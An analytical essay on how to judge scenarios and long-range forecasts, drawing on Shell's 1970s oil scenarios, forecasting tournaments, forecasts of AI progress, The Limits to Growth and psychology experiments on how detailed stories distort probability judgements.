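The most famous scenarios written to change minds are those of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, an economist who directed the company's business environment division from 1971 to 1981, described how it came to use them in *Scenarios* (1985).

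Shell's planning system in the 1960s assumed steady growth. A study looking ahead to the year 2000 suggested that this growth could not last, and that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. Wack, then at Shell's French company, tried planning with scenarios instead. He produced four by combining two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would liberalize its oil market, but managers could draw only obvious and conflicting advice from them. Four scenarios for the whole company in 1971 were no more useful. The managers were used to betting millions of dollars on exploratory drilling, but there they had geological theories to guide their judgement, while the scenarios only listed things that might happen.

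The planners then studied the oil-producing countries one by one. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves, but pumping as fast as the companies wished would earn it more than it could usefully spend, so oil in the ground was a better investment than money in the bank. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would prefer higher prices to higher output. Wack's team concluded that no country had both the reserves and the motive to meet the expected demand, and they treated a disruption as largely predetermined. Wack compared this to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which one can say which day the water will reach each city downstream.

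In September 1972 they showed top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family, producers restricted supply, prices rose sharply by the end of 1975, and governments and companies responded in different ways. The B family described how the world might avoid this, and its job was to make that hope look unreasonable. One B scenario required what the team called three miracles:

1. Explorers would have to find enough oil in every major region at once. Shell's own staff gave this a 30 per cent chance in each region taken separately. With, say, four independent regions, the chance of succeeding in all four would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent.
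2. Producing countries would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers.
3. With no spare capacity left anywhere, there could be no war, accident or unexpected peak in demand.

The executives paid attention, and the planners thought they had also won over many of the managers below them. But in the following months they found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Wack says this shock made the planners change their goal. They had been trying to produce scenarios they would not be ashamed to compare with later events, and now they wanted managers to question their own picture of the business and build a new one.

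The 1973 scenarios therefore dropped the B family and treated the disruption as certain but its date as uncertain. Wack's team told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refining and marketing managers that their industry was about to become a low-growth one. The team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to estimate how much the company would regret having prepared too soon. Arab producers imposed an oil embargo in October 1973, and Wack writes that any managers who still had doubts were soon convinced.

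### Testimony and evidence

The man who ran the exercise published this account twelve years later. He admits that six scenarios were far too many and that the first round changed little behaviour, and these admissions are easier to believe because they count against his own interest. But he does not say how he arrived at the figure of a third of decision centres, and he gives no such figure for the 1973 round. His remark about October also makes the effect of the scenarios hard to isolate, because an embargo would have changed an oil manager's view of the world without them. He can more reasonably claim that managers who already had words to describe the crisis responded to it faster.

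Shell (2013) makes a larger claim, that the 1973 scenarios led to gains of billions of dollars because the company sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. Checking this would require knowing what Shell would have sold anyway once prices rose. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022) also argues for the value of scenarios, but he too draws on personal experience at Shell and elsewhere.

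Other accounts partly support the story. The Harvard Business Review (2013) reported that Shell's planners had "to some extent" envisioned the crises of the decade, but that scenario planning there was never really about predicting the future. It also said that the first oil-price scenarios had reached senior executives by mid-1971, and that Shell brought Wack in at about that time to get the executives' attention. If so, the planners cared about their effect on executives before the disappointment of 1972, and the change of goal may have been less abrupt than he remembered.

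The warning did not require scenarios. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* mentions a study by BP, a rival, that forecast that oil exporters would choose to restrict supply. Shell's own study looking ahead to the year 2000 had already pointed the same way. If the scenarios contributed something, it was by getting people to act on the warning. But most companies that write scenarios, including Shell, struggle to turn them into decisions, according to strategy+business. A record of what each decision centre built and sold before October 1973, comparing the third that acted early with the rest, would be much better evidence of the scenarios' effect than anyone's recollection.

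Wack's purpose also required accuracy. He held that a manager has good judgement when his mental map matches the fundamentals of the real world. Had oil stayed cheap until 1988, managers who had learned to see their business differently would have learned something false, and this would have harmed the company. The phantom scenarios were an attempt to estimate that harm.

### Predicting, deciding and learning

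Hulme and Dessai (2008), in *Predicting, deciding, learning*, distinguished three measures of a scenario's success: whether the future turned out as the scenario described, whether people made good decisions with its help, and whether they learned from it. They applied these measures to the national climate scenarios that the United Kingdom published between 1991 and 2002.

They also distinguished the scenario as a product from the process of making it. People may benefit from making a scenario even if the resulting document is worthless, and the document may also be valuable to people who didn't help make it. The distinction matters when someone defends a published scenario by pointing to what its authors learned, because its readers may not learn the same things.

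Each measure has its own difficulty. In 2008 the oldest of the British scenarios was seventeen years old, a short time when the subject is a century of climate change. The scenarios also depended on assumptions about emissions, which may not hold. If a scenario is meant as a warning, people may heed it and prevent what it describes, which makes the prediction wrong.

Decisions are no easier to judge. A council may benefit from a sea wall it built because of a mistaken scenario, or follow a sound scenario and get a bad result through bad luck. Judging the scenario's effect also requires an estimate of what the council would have done without it, which is the same problem as with Shell's billions. People can easily report that they have learned something, but this is hard to verify because they are poor judges of their own learning, as they are of their own understanding.

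Whether the Shell scenarios look like a triumph or a myth depends on the measure used. The 1972 set correctly anticipated a supply disruption and a large rise in prices, but placed them about two years too late. It led perhaps a third of decision centres to prepare. It is unknown how much anyone learned from the 1973 set beyond what they learned from the embargo.

### Purposes named afterwards

That freedom is the most serious problem for the adequacy-for-purpose view. Suppose an economist forecasts a housing crash that doesn't happen. She can say she meant the forecast as a warning. If nobody heeded it, she can say she meant to start a discussion, and if nobody discussed it, she can say that writing it clarified her own thinking. Parker's definition for a single instance does not rule out these defences, because using the forecast did achieve some purpose, as using almost any model does.

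Switching to a weaker purpose is sometimes legitimate. The philosopher Joel Katzav doubts that we can tell whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term change within stated margins. He suggests asking only whether their results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that we have no good reason to think they could not happen. Parker treats this as a switch to an easier purpose, and recommends it when evidence for the harder one is lacking. The switch is honest if the modeller also makes a weaker claim. Someone who says that her scenario shows only a possibility has to stop recommending measures that make sense only if it is likely. The economist's forecast should also still be judged inadequate as a forecast, even if it turned out to be useful for something else.

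An obvious safeguard is to declare a model's purpose in advance. Edmonds and his co-authors want modellers to state it when they submit a paper, so that editors and readers know how to judge the work. Wack did better than the economist in this respect. On his account, he adopted the new goal after managers had failed to act but before events had tested any forecast, so he was not excusing a wrong prediction. A memorandum from early 1973 stating the goal would be better evidence of that timing than his 1985 article.

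Declaring a purpose does not make it testable. Hardly any publication could fail "to stimulate debate", for example. Authors can also specify the intended users and what result would count as failure, such as fewer than half of the refinery managers reviewing their expansion plans by December. This rules out the vaguest excuses, but an author can still choose a standard that is easy to meet, and managers may review their plans for some other reason, such as an embargo. An author can also declare several purposes and emphasize whichever one the model achieves, which is one way to read *The Limits to Growth*.

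Readers may also use a model for purposes its author didn't declare. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that purpose can be a poor tool for evaluation when the people who generate data are separate from those who use them. Her example comes from research on microbes, but a published scenario has the same problem, since its author doesn't know who will read it or how they will use it. One could judge the scenario by how people actually use it, and Parker's definitions permit this because they include users in a type of use. But the author may then be blamed for a reading she expressly warned against, and the definitions don't specify how much misuse she should have foreseen.

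Parker's other definition offers a different safeguard by looking for reliable success over many uses of the same type. Companies have written many scenarios since the 1970s, and a record of what followed would be harder to explain away than a single story. But someone has to choose the type, and the answer could depend on whether the record covers all corporate scenarios, only those of oil companies, or only those that Wack's team wrote. A scenario of an unprecedented event may not belong to any type that has a record.

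### Bad purposes

A model can also serve a bad purpose well. A company may commission a model to deceive people into thinking its waste is harmless. If the model convinces them, it is adequate for that purpose.

A defender of the view can reply that judging a model adequate for its purpose does not mean approving of the model. We can call a forged banknote an excellent forgery without wanting more of them. Parker adds that when a purpose is practical, such as protecting people from floods, the model usually contributes by predicting or explaining something, so it has to get some facts right. Parker's point covers most honest uses, but not persuasion, where a false belief may serve the user better than a true one. It also provides no way to judge the purpose itself.

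Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that scientific assessment can take account of values other than truth if it includes goals traditionally considered outside science. A council could then mark a model down because residents cannot understand it or because it answers only questions that matter to landowners. Including such goals makes them explicit, but people who disagree about them will still disagree about how good the model is.

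Accounts of the purpose of Shell's scenarios differ. Wack describes an effort to help managers see clearly. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, fear of state regulation led the company to recast itself as a coordinator of political, social and moral relationships as well as economic ones, and projecting a virtuous image and showing promising futures for oil became central to Shell. The same scenarios could serve both purposes. A citizen might welcome their use to help managers see clearly but object to their use to discourage regulation.

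Kahn faced the sharpest form of the objection, because many people thought it wrong to plan for nuclear war at all. Kahn (1962) replied in *In Defense of Thinking* that refusing to think about a horror can help it continue. His example was Victorian England, which tolerated the forced prostitution of thousands of girls long after most of the Continent had ended it, partly because respectable people would not discuss it.

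This is a good reason to think about nuclear war, but not to accept Kahn's conclusions about it. He held that the United States could fight a controlled war that spared cities, and should adopt a strategy to keep a war within those limits. Shuttleworth, in *Closed System*, wrote that this had become orthodoxy among western strategists, although Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions. If Shuttleworth was right, Kahn succeeded in changing how his readers thought, but they still had no good evidence that a nuclear war would stay controlled.

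## How well the course of a society can be forecast

If nobody could predict the course of a society, every model would fail a test of its predictions, and people would have to choose between models on other grounds. Researchers have tested forecasters since the 1980s, mostly by comparing their predictions with a baseline. A baseline is a forecast that requires no knowledge of the subject, such as that nothing will change or that the recent trend will continue. A forecaster who cannot beat the baseline may often be right, but has not shown any skill.

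### Political experts and tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of such forecasts and published it as a book in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). An expert might be asked whether economic growth would be below 1.75 per cent, above 3.25 per cent or in between, and would divide ten points among the three answers (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*).

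The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. In their own fields, they struggled to beat experts from other fields. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, deny that the study showed experts doing no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, as many people have since claimed. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the comparison favoured the chimpanzees, because the questions were hard and left out answers that only an ignorant person would give, such as growth of a million per cent. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, replies that the right baseline is simple extrapolation, and that experts did badly against it.

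Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, so they had little to gain from being accurate. In 2011, IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence, began a contest with stronger incentives. Five research teams competed to give the best probabilities on questions about such things as the price of oil or changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the questions were generally about events between a month and a year ahead, and that the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10 and 90 per cent.

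The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts. That figure probably includes many easy days, since the answer is often fairly clear shortly before a question closes. The method's 60 per cent improvement over the simple average of a control group is better evidence of skill. The project randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions, and found that training and teamwork each improved accuracy by about 10 per cent. Better formulas for combining forecasts added another 35 per cent. Each year the project put its best 2 per cent of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. They did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they would have if they had only been lucky.

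AI systems now enter similar contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI systems had matched superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that many questions on the institute's leaderboard come with a market price, which a forecaster can copy. By 11 August, 442 of the forecasters there had scored worse than the market price, and none had beaten it after adjustment for the number of forecasters tested. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, from another 2026 tournament, show professional forecasters still ahead of the bots.

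### Twenty-five years ahead

Tournament questions usually close within a year, whereas many models of societies cover decades. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock gave small groups longer-range questions, which he and his colleagues scored after the last ones fell due in 2022. The groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 questions also covered border changes, including secessions. The researchers chose these subjects because such changes are slow but do happen. Over 25 years, 12 per cent of the nuclear questions and 23 per cent of the border questions ended in a change.

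One baseline gave every change a probability of zero. The other used the rate at which changes actually happened, which nobody could have known beforehand. On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat both baselines by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. Their Brier score, where lower is better, averaged 0.034 over all periods, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. On borders, both groups beat the second baseline, but the specialists had no advantage over the others (0.097 against 0.092).

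Errors grew as forecasts reached further into the future, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, also reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Nuclear specialists' scores fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five, and other forecasters' from 0.93 to 0.89. The equivalent figure for borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

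The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps in forecasting an event when its causes are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. A specialist can check whether a country has the technical means and motives it needs to build a nuclear bomb, but borders change for too many different reasons to be forecast this way.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and there were just four specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 0.1, so they could not distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 4 per cent, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. The specialists also gave Iran an average probability of 0.52, and Tetlock and colleagues regard Iran as a close call. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had tested a bomb, but a nuclear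 war would have eliminated that lead.

### Individual lives and social trends

Societies consist of people, and researchers have found it very hard to predict what will happen to particular people. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used the same data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000 to predict six outcomes when the child was fifteen, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The data contained 12,942 variables from the child's first nine years. The organizers gave the teams the later outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes had been withheld. This was easier than real forecasting, in which nobody has any of the later outcomes.

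The organizers measured accuracy by

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the outcome for a family, *ŷ* the team's prediction and *ȳ* the average outcome in the data the teams could see. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 sounds better than it is, because it reduces the typical size of the error by only about a tenth. The baseline used four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself or something close to it at age nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate, and many others were worse.

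The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, so a more sophisticated method would probably not have helped much. The data, which excluded genes and location, may have lacked the necessary information, or the outcomes may depend partly on later chance events. Researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data and believed they had learned something from them. Salganik and his colleagues, who include Watts, leave open how to reconcile that belief with the poor predictions. Perhaps the researchers understood less than they thought, or perhaps prediction is a poor test of understanding, as Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account suggests. The researchers' understanding may also have been correct without explaining why such lives are hard to predict.

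Totals and averages could be easier to predict than single lives, since accidents partly cancel out. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested this with twelve monthly measures for the United States, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. Starting in May 2020, 86 teams of scientists used 39 months of past data to make monthly forecasts for the coming year. Six months later, 120 teams, some of them new, made forecasts with more data. The researchers compared the forecasts with the past average, a random walk (roughly, assuming the next value will resemble the last) and a straight-line trend. In the first round, 802 members of the public also made forecasts.

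In that round, the scientists beat all three statistical baselines on only one of the twelve measures, people's explicit bias about gender and careers. They were more accurate than the public on four measures, with no clear difference on the other eight. In the second round they beat all three baselines on five measures, but their errors on polarization were about twice as large as those of the straight line. Only one of the best teams from the first round was among the winners of the second, so most of the early winners may have been lucky.

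The pandemic made this an unusually hard test, because the past data came from before it or from its first months. The scientists did better if they had published on the subject, worked across disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that knowing how a society works is enough to forecast it a year ahead, and straight-line forecasts were harder to beat than many social scientists would have expected.

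### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are a different kind of test, because AI changes so quickly that a forecast of no change is easy to beat. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the field, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast developments in 2025. The group was not representative of the public, since half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results. Scores on two benchmarks changed while the survey was open, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, so the table gives their starting values before and after the announcement.

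| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
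| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasts of benchmarks were mostly accurate, but forecasts of AI's place in society were much less so. Revenue was nearly double the forecast, partly because the starting figure was outdated. Many forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it rose nearly fivefold. OpenAI raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, although forecasters had put the chance of it doing so at only 30 per cent.

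An earlier group of forecasters had done far worse at predicting benchmark results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 of the institute's 172 questions whose answers were known by then. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent, and experts 8.6 per cent. For this result and the outcomes on three benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. In 2026 the institute again found that experts were underestimating benchmark results.

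These forecasters were too optimistic about at least one technology, expecting machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than assuming no change or extrapolating the trend. The median forecasts were much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

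Accurate forecasts on smaller questions may not show who is right about larger ones. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster gains on benchmarks, but they were about as accurate as people who expected such machines later. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are weak evidence of how soon machines will replace workers.

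### Half a century of *The Limits to Growth*

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based *The Limits to Growth* on World3, a computer model of the world from 1900 to 2100. It follows population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution, each of which affects the others. For the "standard run", they assumed that past relationships would continue to hold. In this run, population and industry grow into the twenty-first century and then fall steeply as resources become scarce.

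Industry grows because it produces the means to build more industry. But as the best mines and oilfields run down, more capital has to go into extraction. A simplified version with round numbers shows how this can turn growth into decline. Suppose that producing one unit of output a year takes three units of capital, that a third of output goes into new capital, and that 7 per cent of capital wears out each year. If a share *f* of all capital goes into extraction and only the rest produces output, capital grows at the rate

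*g* = (1 − *f*)/9 − 0.07

When *f* is 0.05, capital grows by about 3.6 per cent a year. Once *f* passes 0.37, capital wears out faster than industry can replace it. Farms and hospitals in the model depend on industrial goods, so food and health care also decline, and more people die.

The Limits to Growth also ran its model under other assumptions. With twice the stock of resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. Better technology delayed the end of growth, but not beyond 2100. The model settled into a steady state only with limits on births and investment as well.

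The stated aim of *The Limits to Growth* was to learn how growth would tend to end, not to predict exact figures. But even if its graphs are read loosely, the book made a conditional forecast with a time limit. It concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was a sudden decline in population and industry.

Many of those who later mocked *The Limits to Growth* overlooked this forecast. They pointed to a table in which known oil reserves would last 20 years if use kept growing, and noted that the oil had not run out. The same table gave 50 years if reserves proved five times as large, and *The Limits to Growth* did not claim that no one would find more.

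Researchers at the University of Sussex criticised the model more seriously in *Models of Doom* (1973). They complained that the data were poor and that the model lumped rich and poor countries together. Their main objection was that it let industry and population grow exponentially but allowed technology only limited improvements. When the Sussex group let resources and pollution control improve by a per cent or two every year, the collapse was postponed indefinitely. Meadows and her colleagues replied that such improvements cost money and take time, and that nobody can assume they will continue for ever. In terms of the simplified formula, the two groups disagreed about whether *f* would rise. Growth before 1970 could not show which group was right, because *f* hardly changes while resources are plentiful.

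In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared three of the runs with data for 1970 to 2000. He found that the standard run fitted well and the runs with comprehensive technology or deliberate stabilization fitted worse. The stabilized run assumed policies that no government had adopted, so its poor fit shows only that this condition was not met. It provides no evidence that a collapse will follow, although many readers took Turner's findings as a vindication.

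In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared observed data with model runs from the 2004 edition of *The Limits to Growth*, which was written when three decades of the data were already available. Two runs fitted best, one that assumed doubled resources and one that assumed comprehensive technology. In both, growth stops within about a decade of her study. Collapse follows in the run with doubled resources, and a milder decline follows in the technology run.

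Both runs cannot be right about what comes next, and their fit to the past does little to help anyone choose between them. In terms of probability,

odds after the data = odds before the data × *P*(data | collapse) / *P*(data | milder decline)

If we would expect nearly the same figures up to 2020 from both runs, the fraction is close to 1, and fifty years of agreement barely change the odds. Someone who believes in continued growth could also have expected most of those figures. Turner and Herrington compared the data with the model's own runs, but the forecasting studies suggest also comparing the model with an extension of the 1970 trends. A model that predicted the data better than those trends would have shown some skill, though still mostly at forecasting growth.

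The two quantities that cause the collapse are also the hardest to measure. Nobody knows the total amount of resources that people will be able to use, and Turner had to use carbon dioxide as a proxy for persistent pollution in general. In the standard run, industrial output per head begins to fall in about 2015, but world industry has continued to grow. This counts against the run's timing, which *The Limits to Growth* had disclaimed, but not against the doubled-resources run, in which the fall comes later. The deadline for the main forecast is about 2072, and the forecast applies only if the trends of 1972 continue, but population growth has already departed from its trend.

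### What can be scored

Forecasters can build a track record on precise questions that come up often and close soon, such as next month's oil price, a benchmark score in December or the number of evictions in a city. Törnberg and Uitermark argue that there can be no strict laws of society, because people can notice any regularity and undo it. The forecasting tournaments suggest that forecasters do not need such laws to predict a few months or a year ahead, and sometimes further when the subject changes slowly. A model that claims to forecast over these periods should therefore have to beat extrapolation, and its makers cannot excuse a failure by saying that societies are unpredictable.

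Even a precisely worded forecast can be impossible to check. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that studied old long-range forecasts, warned that nobody may still be measuring the relevant quantity when a forecast falls due. This can happen within months. The survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' power to persuade people, but OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question could not be answered.

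Many of the most useful forecasts are conditional and, like Clark's about integration, are not scored if the condition is never met. The political scientist Paul Poast points out that policymakers want to know what would change the chance of Iran getting a nuclear bomb, as well as how large that chance is.

Claims about unprecedented events over many decades cannot yet be scored, and a good record on other questions is currently a poor substitute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's data, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100, so the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more optimistic or more alarmed than the others.

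It is still possible to check whether someone's long-range forecasts are consistent. If the chance of a nuclear war is *f* in every year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1 per cent chance each year amounts to a 63.4 per cent chance over a century. Someone who accepts the yearly figure but gives 5 per cent for the century has made a mistake that can be found without waiting a hundred years. But someone whose estimates are consistent can still be wrong about the yearly figure. More of the institute's questions from 2022 fall due in 2030, and the results will show whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight.

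## Whether scenarios improve or distort judgement

Nobody can yet check most claims about the coming decades, so people who write scenarios about them often defend their work by what it does for readers, as Kahn and Wack did. Psychologists can test this defence. Their experiments have measured whether scenarios change people's beliefs, make them more confident, lead them to consider outcomes they had overlooked, or help them give better answers to checkable questions. A convincing lie can also change beliefs and raise confidence, so neither effect is a sign of understanding. Better answers are a sign of it, including answers to what-if questions, and so is considering more outcomes, if the added ones deserve consideration.

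### Why detail persuades

A story about the future usually consists of steps that must all happen. Its probability is

*P*(all steps) = *P*(*A*₁) × *P*(*A*₂ | *A*₁) × *P*(*A*₃ | *A*₁ and *A*₂) × …

where *P*(*A*₂ | *A*₁) is the probability of the second step if the first has happened. Suppose that a story has ten steps, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it. Every step is likely, but the probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. For the story to be as likely as not, each step would need a probability of about 0.93. Another step multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1, so added detail can never make a story more probable. This is the conjunction rule: *A* and *B* together are never more probable than *B* alone.

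People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, which is impossible. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The forecasters made a smaller error of the same kind about a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, estimating its probability at 0.22 per cent on its own and 0.36 per cent when the description added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

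No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland had learned of a possible cause that the others may not have thought of, and they might sensibly have raised their estimates. On this reading, the lower estimate was the mistake, and the scenario helped forecasters consider a cause they would have overlooked. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no evidence about which of two small probabilities was more accurate.

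This reading does not explain what people do when they can compare the two options directly. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman offered students bets on a die with four green faces and two red ones. They would roll it 20 times, and a student would win $25 if her chosen sequence came up on successive rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence comes up whenever the longer one does, but 65 per cent of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one, which looks more typical of a die that is mostly green. The problem did not contain the word "probability", so they could not have misunderstood it.

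The wording of a question can prevent many of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, so its percentage cannot be higher, but 65 per cent of the students gave a higher figure. When other students estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent made the error. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins quotes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that people's overconfidence disappeared when he asked how many of 50 questions they had answered correctly, instead of how sure they were of each answer. A scenario describes a single course of events and gives readers nothing to count, but they can still ask how many of 100 equally detailed stories from ten years ago came true.

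She can also question the details one at a time. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the conjunction rule, gives the example of a story in which China does something that starts an arms race, and suggests asking how the storyteller knows it will be China. If he has no particular reason to think so, naming the country makes the story more vivid but less probable.

Detail can still be useful. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that a forecast of inflation between 6 and 9 per cent may be worth more than one between 3 and 12 per cent, although it is less likely to be right. A story with names and dates is also easier to check. Even if a story is improbable, its outcome may not be. If a war could start in twenty mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.02, the probability of war is 0.4.

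### Imagining a single outcome

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when people make up the story themselves. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this. In the first, before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Asking some students in each experiment to explain the outcome they had imagined made no further difference.

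Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily bring it to mind. The psychologist Derek Koehler gave a somewhat different one in a review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that to imagine how something could happen, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it would account for what they know. Meanwhile, they look for evidence that fits, read ambiguous evidence in its favour and neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that requires people to treat a claim as true, even briefly, makes them more confident in it, and reading a scenario seems to be such a task.

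The effect occurs even when people know that the story is hypothetical. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories, then explained why a patient might later have committed suicide, for example, or given money to the Peace Corps. They came to think the event more likely, although they knew it was hypothetical. In a 1983 study, people who had explained a theory about society were still more confident in it a week later. A disclaimer that a scenario is not a prediction may therefore protect readers less than its author hopes.

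Imagining an event can also change what people do. In a 1982 experiment, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance. Their decision to subscribe is not evidence that they understood cable television any better. Similarly, a manager may act on a scenario without learning anything from it.

### Imagining several outcomes

Planners usually write more than one scenario, and this may prevent some of the harm. Earlier experiments had shown that people lean less towards an outcome they have explained if they then explain its opposite. Hirt and Markman wanted to know why, and whether the alternative had to be the opposite. They used events with more than two possible outcomes. Suppose that a pupil moves from special education into an ordinary class, where his work may improve, stay the same or get worse. One person explains why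 it might improve and then why it might stay the same. Another explains why it might get worse and then why it might stay the same. Three accounts of what they are doing lead to different predictions:

- If they split the difference between the outcomes they explained, the person who started with improvement should end up more optimistic.
- If the exercise merely confuses them, both should choose the middle of the scale and have little confidence in their answers.
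- If it prompts them to run through further possibilities of their own, both should settle on whichever outcome is easiest to imagine, and be fairly confident about it.

Hirt and Markman's three experiments supported the last account. People who explained two outcomes went on to consider others that nobody had mentioned, and their judgements leaned less towards the one they had explained first. This is better evidence of wider consideration than people's own reports of it. Explaining a second outcome had this effect only if that outcome was plausible, though it did not have to be the opposite of the first. Wack's 1972 scenarios included a B family that was designed to look unreasonable. If Hirt and Markman's result applies to oil executives, the B family would have done little to make them question the other family.

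Tetlock found that working through several scenarios can cause a different problem. In experiments described in his 2005 book, he asked experts to judge various possible futures, including the break-up of Canada, before and after they worked through scenarios leading to each one. Afterwards they rated too many of the futures as likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 1. The effect was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily. In his main study, foxes had forecast better than "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big idea. But foxes could see how almost any scenario might come true, and they raised the probability of each one they took seriously without lowering the others.

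Canada stayed together, but this alone does not show that the experts were wrong to take its break-up more seriously, since Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995. Probabilities that add up to more than 1 are clearer evidence of a fault, because no outcome could make them right. Suppose an expert gives four mutually exclusive futures probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and after working through scenarios gives them 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The total has risen from 1 to 1.6, so some of the new figures must be too high. She can correct this by making the figures add up to 1 again, which forces her to decide which futures should become less likely as others become more likely. Many scenario exercises omit this step because their organizers do not want participants to think about probabilities at all.

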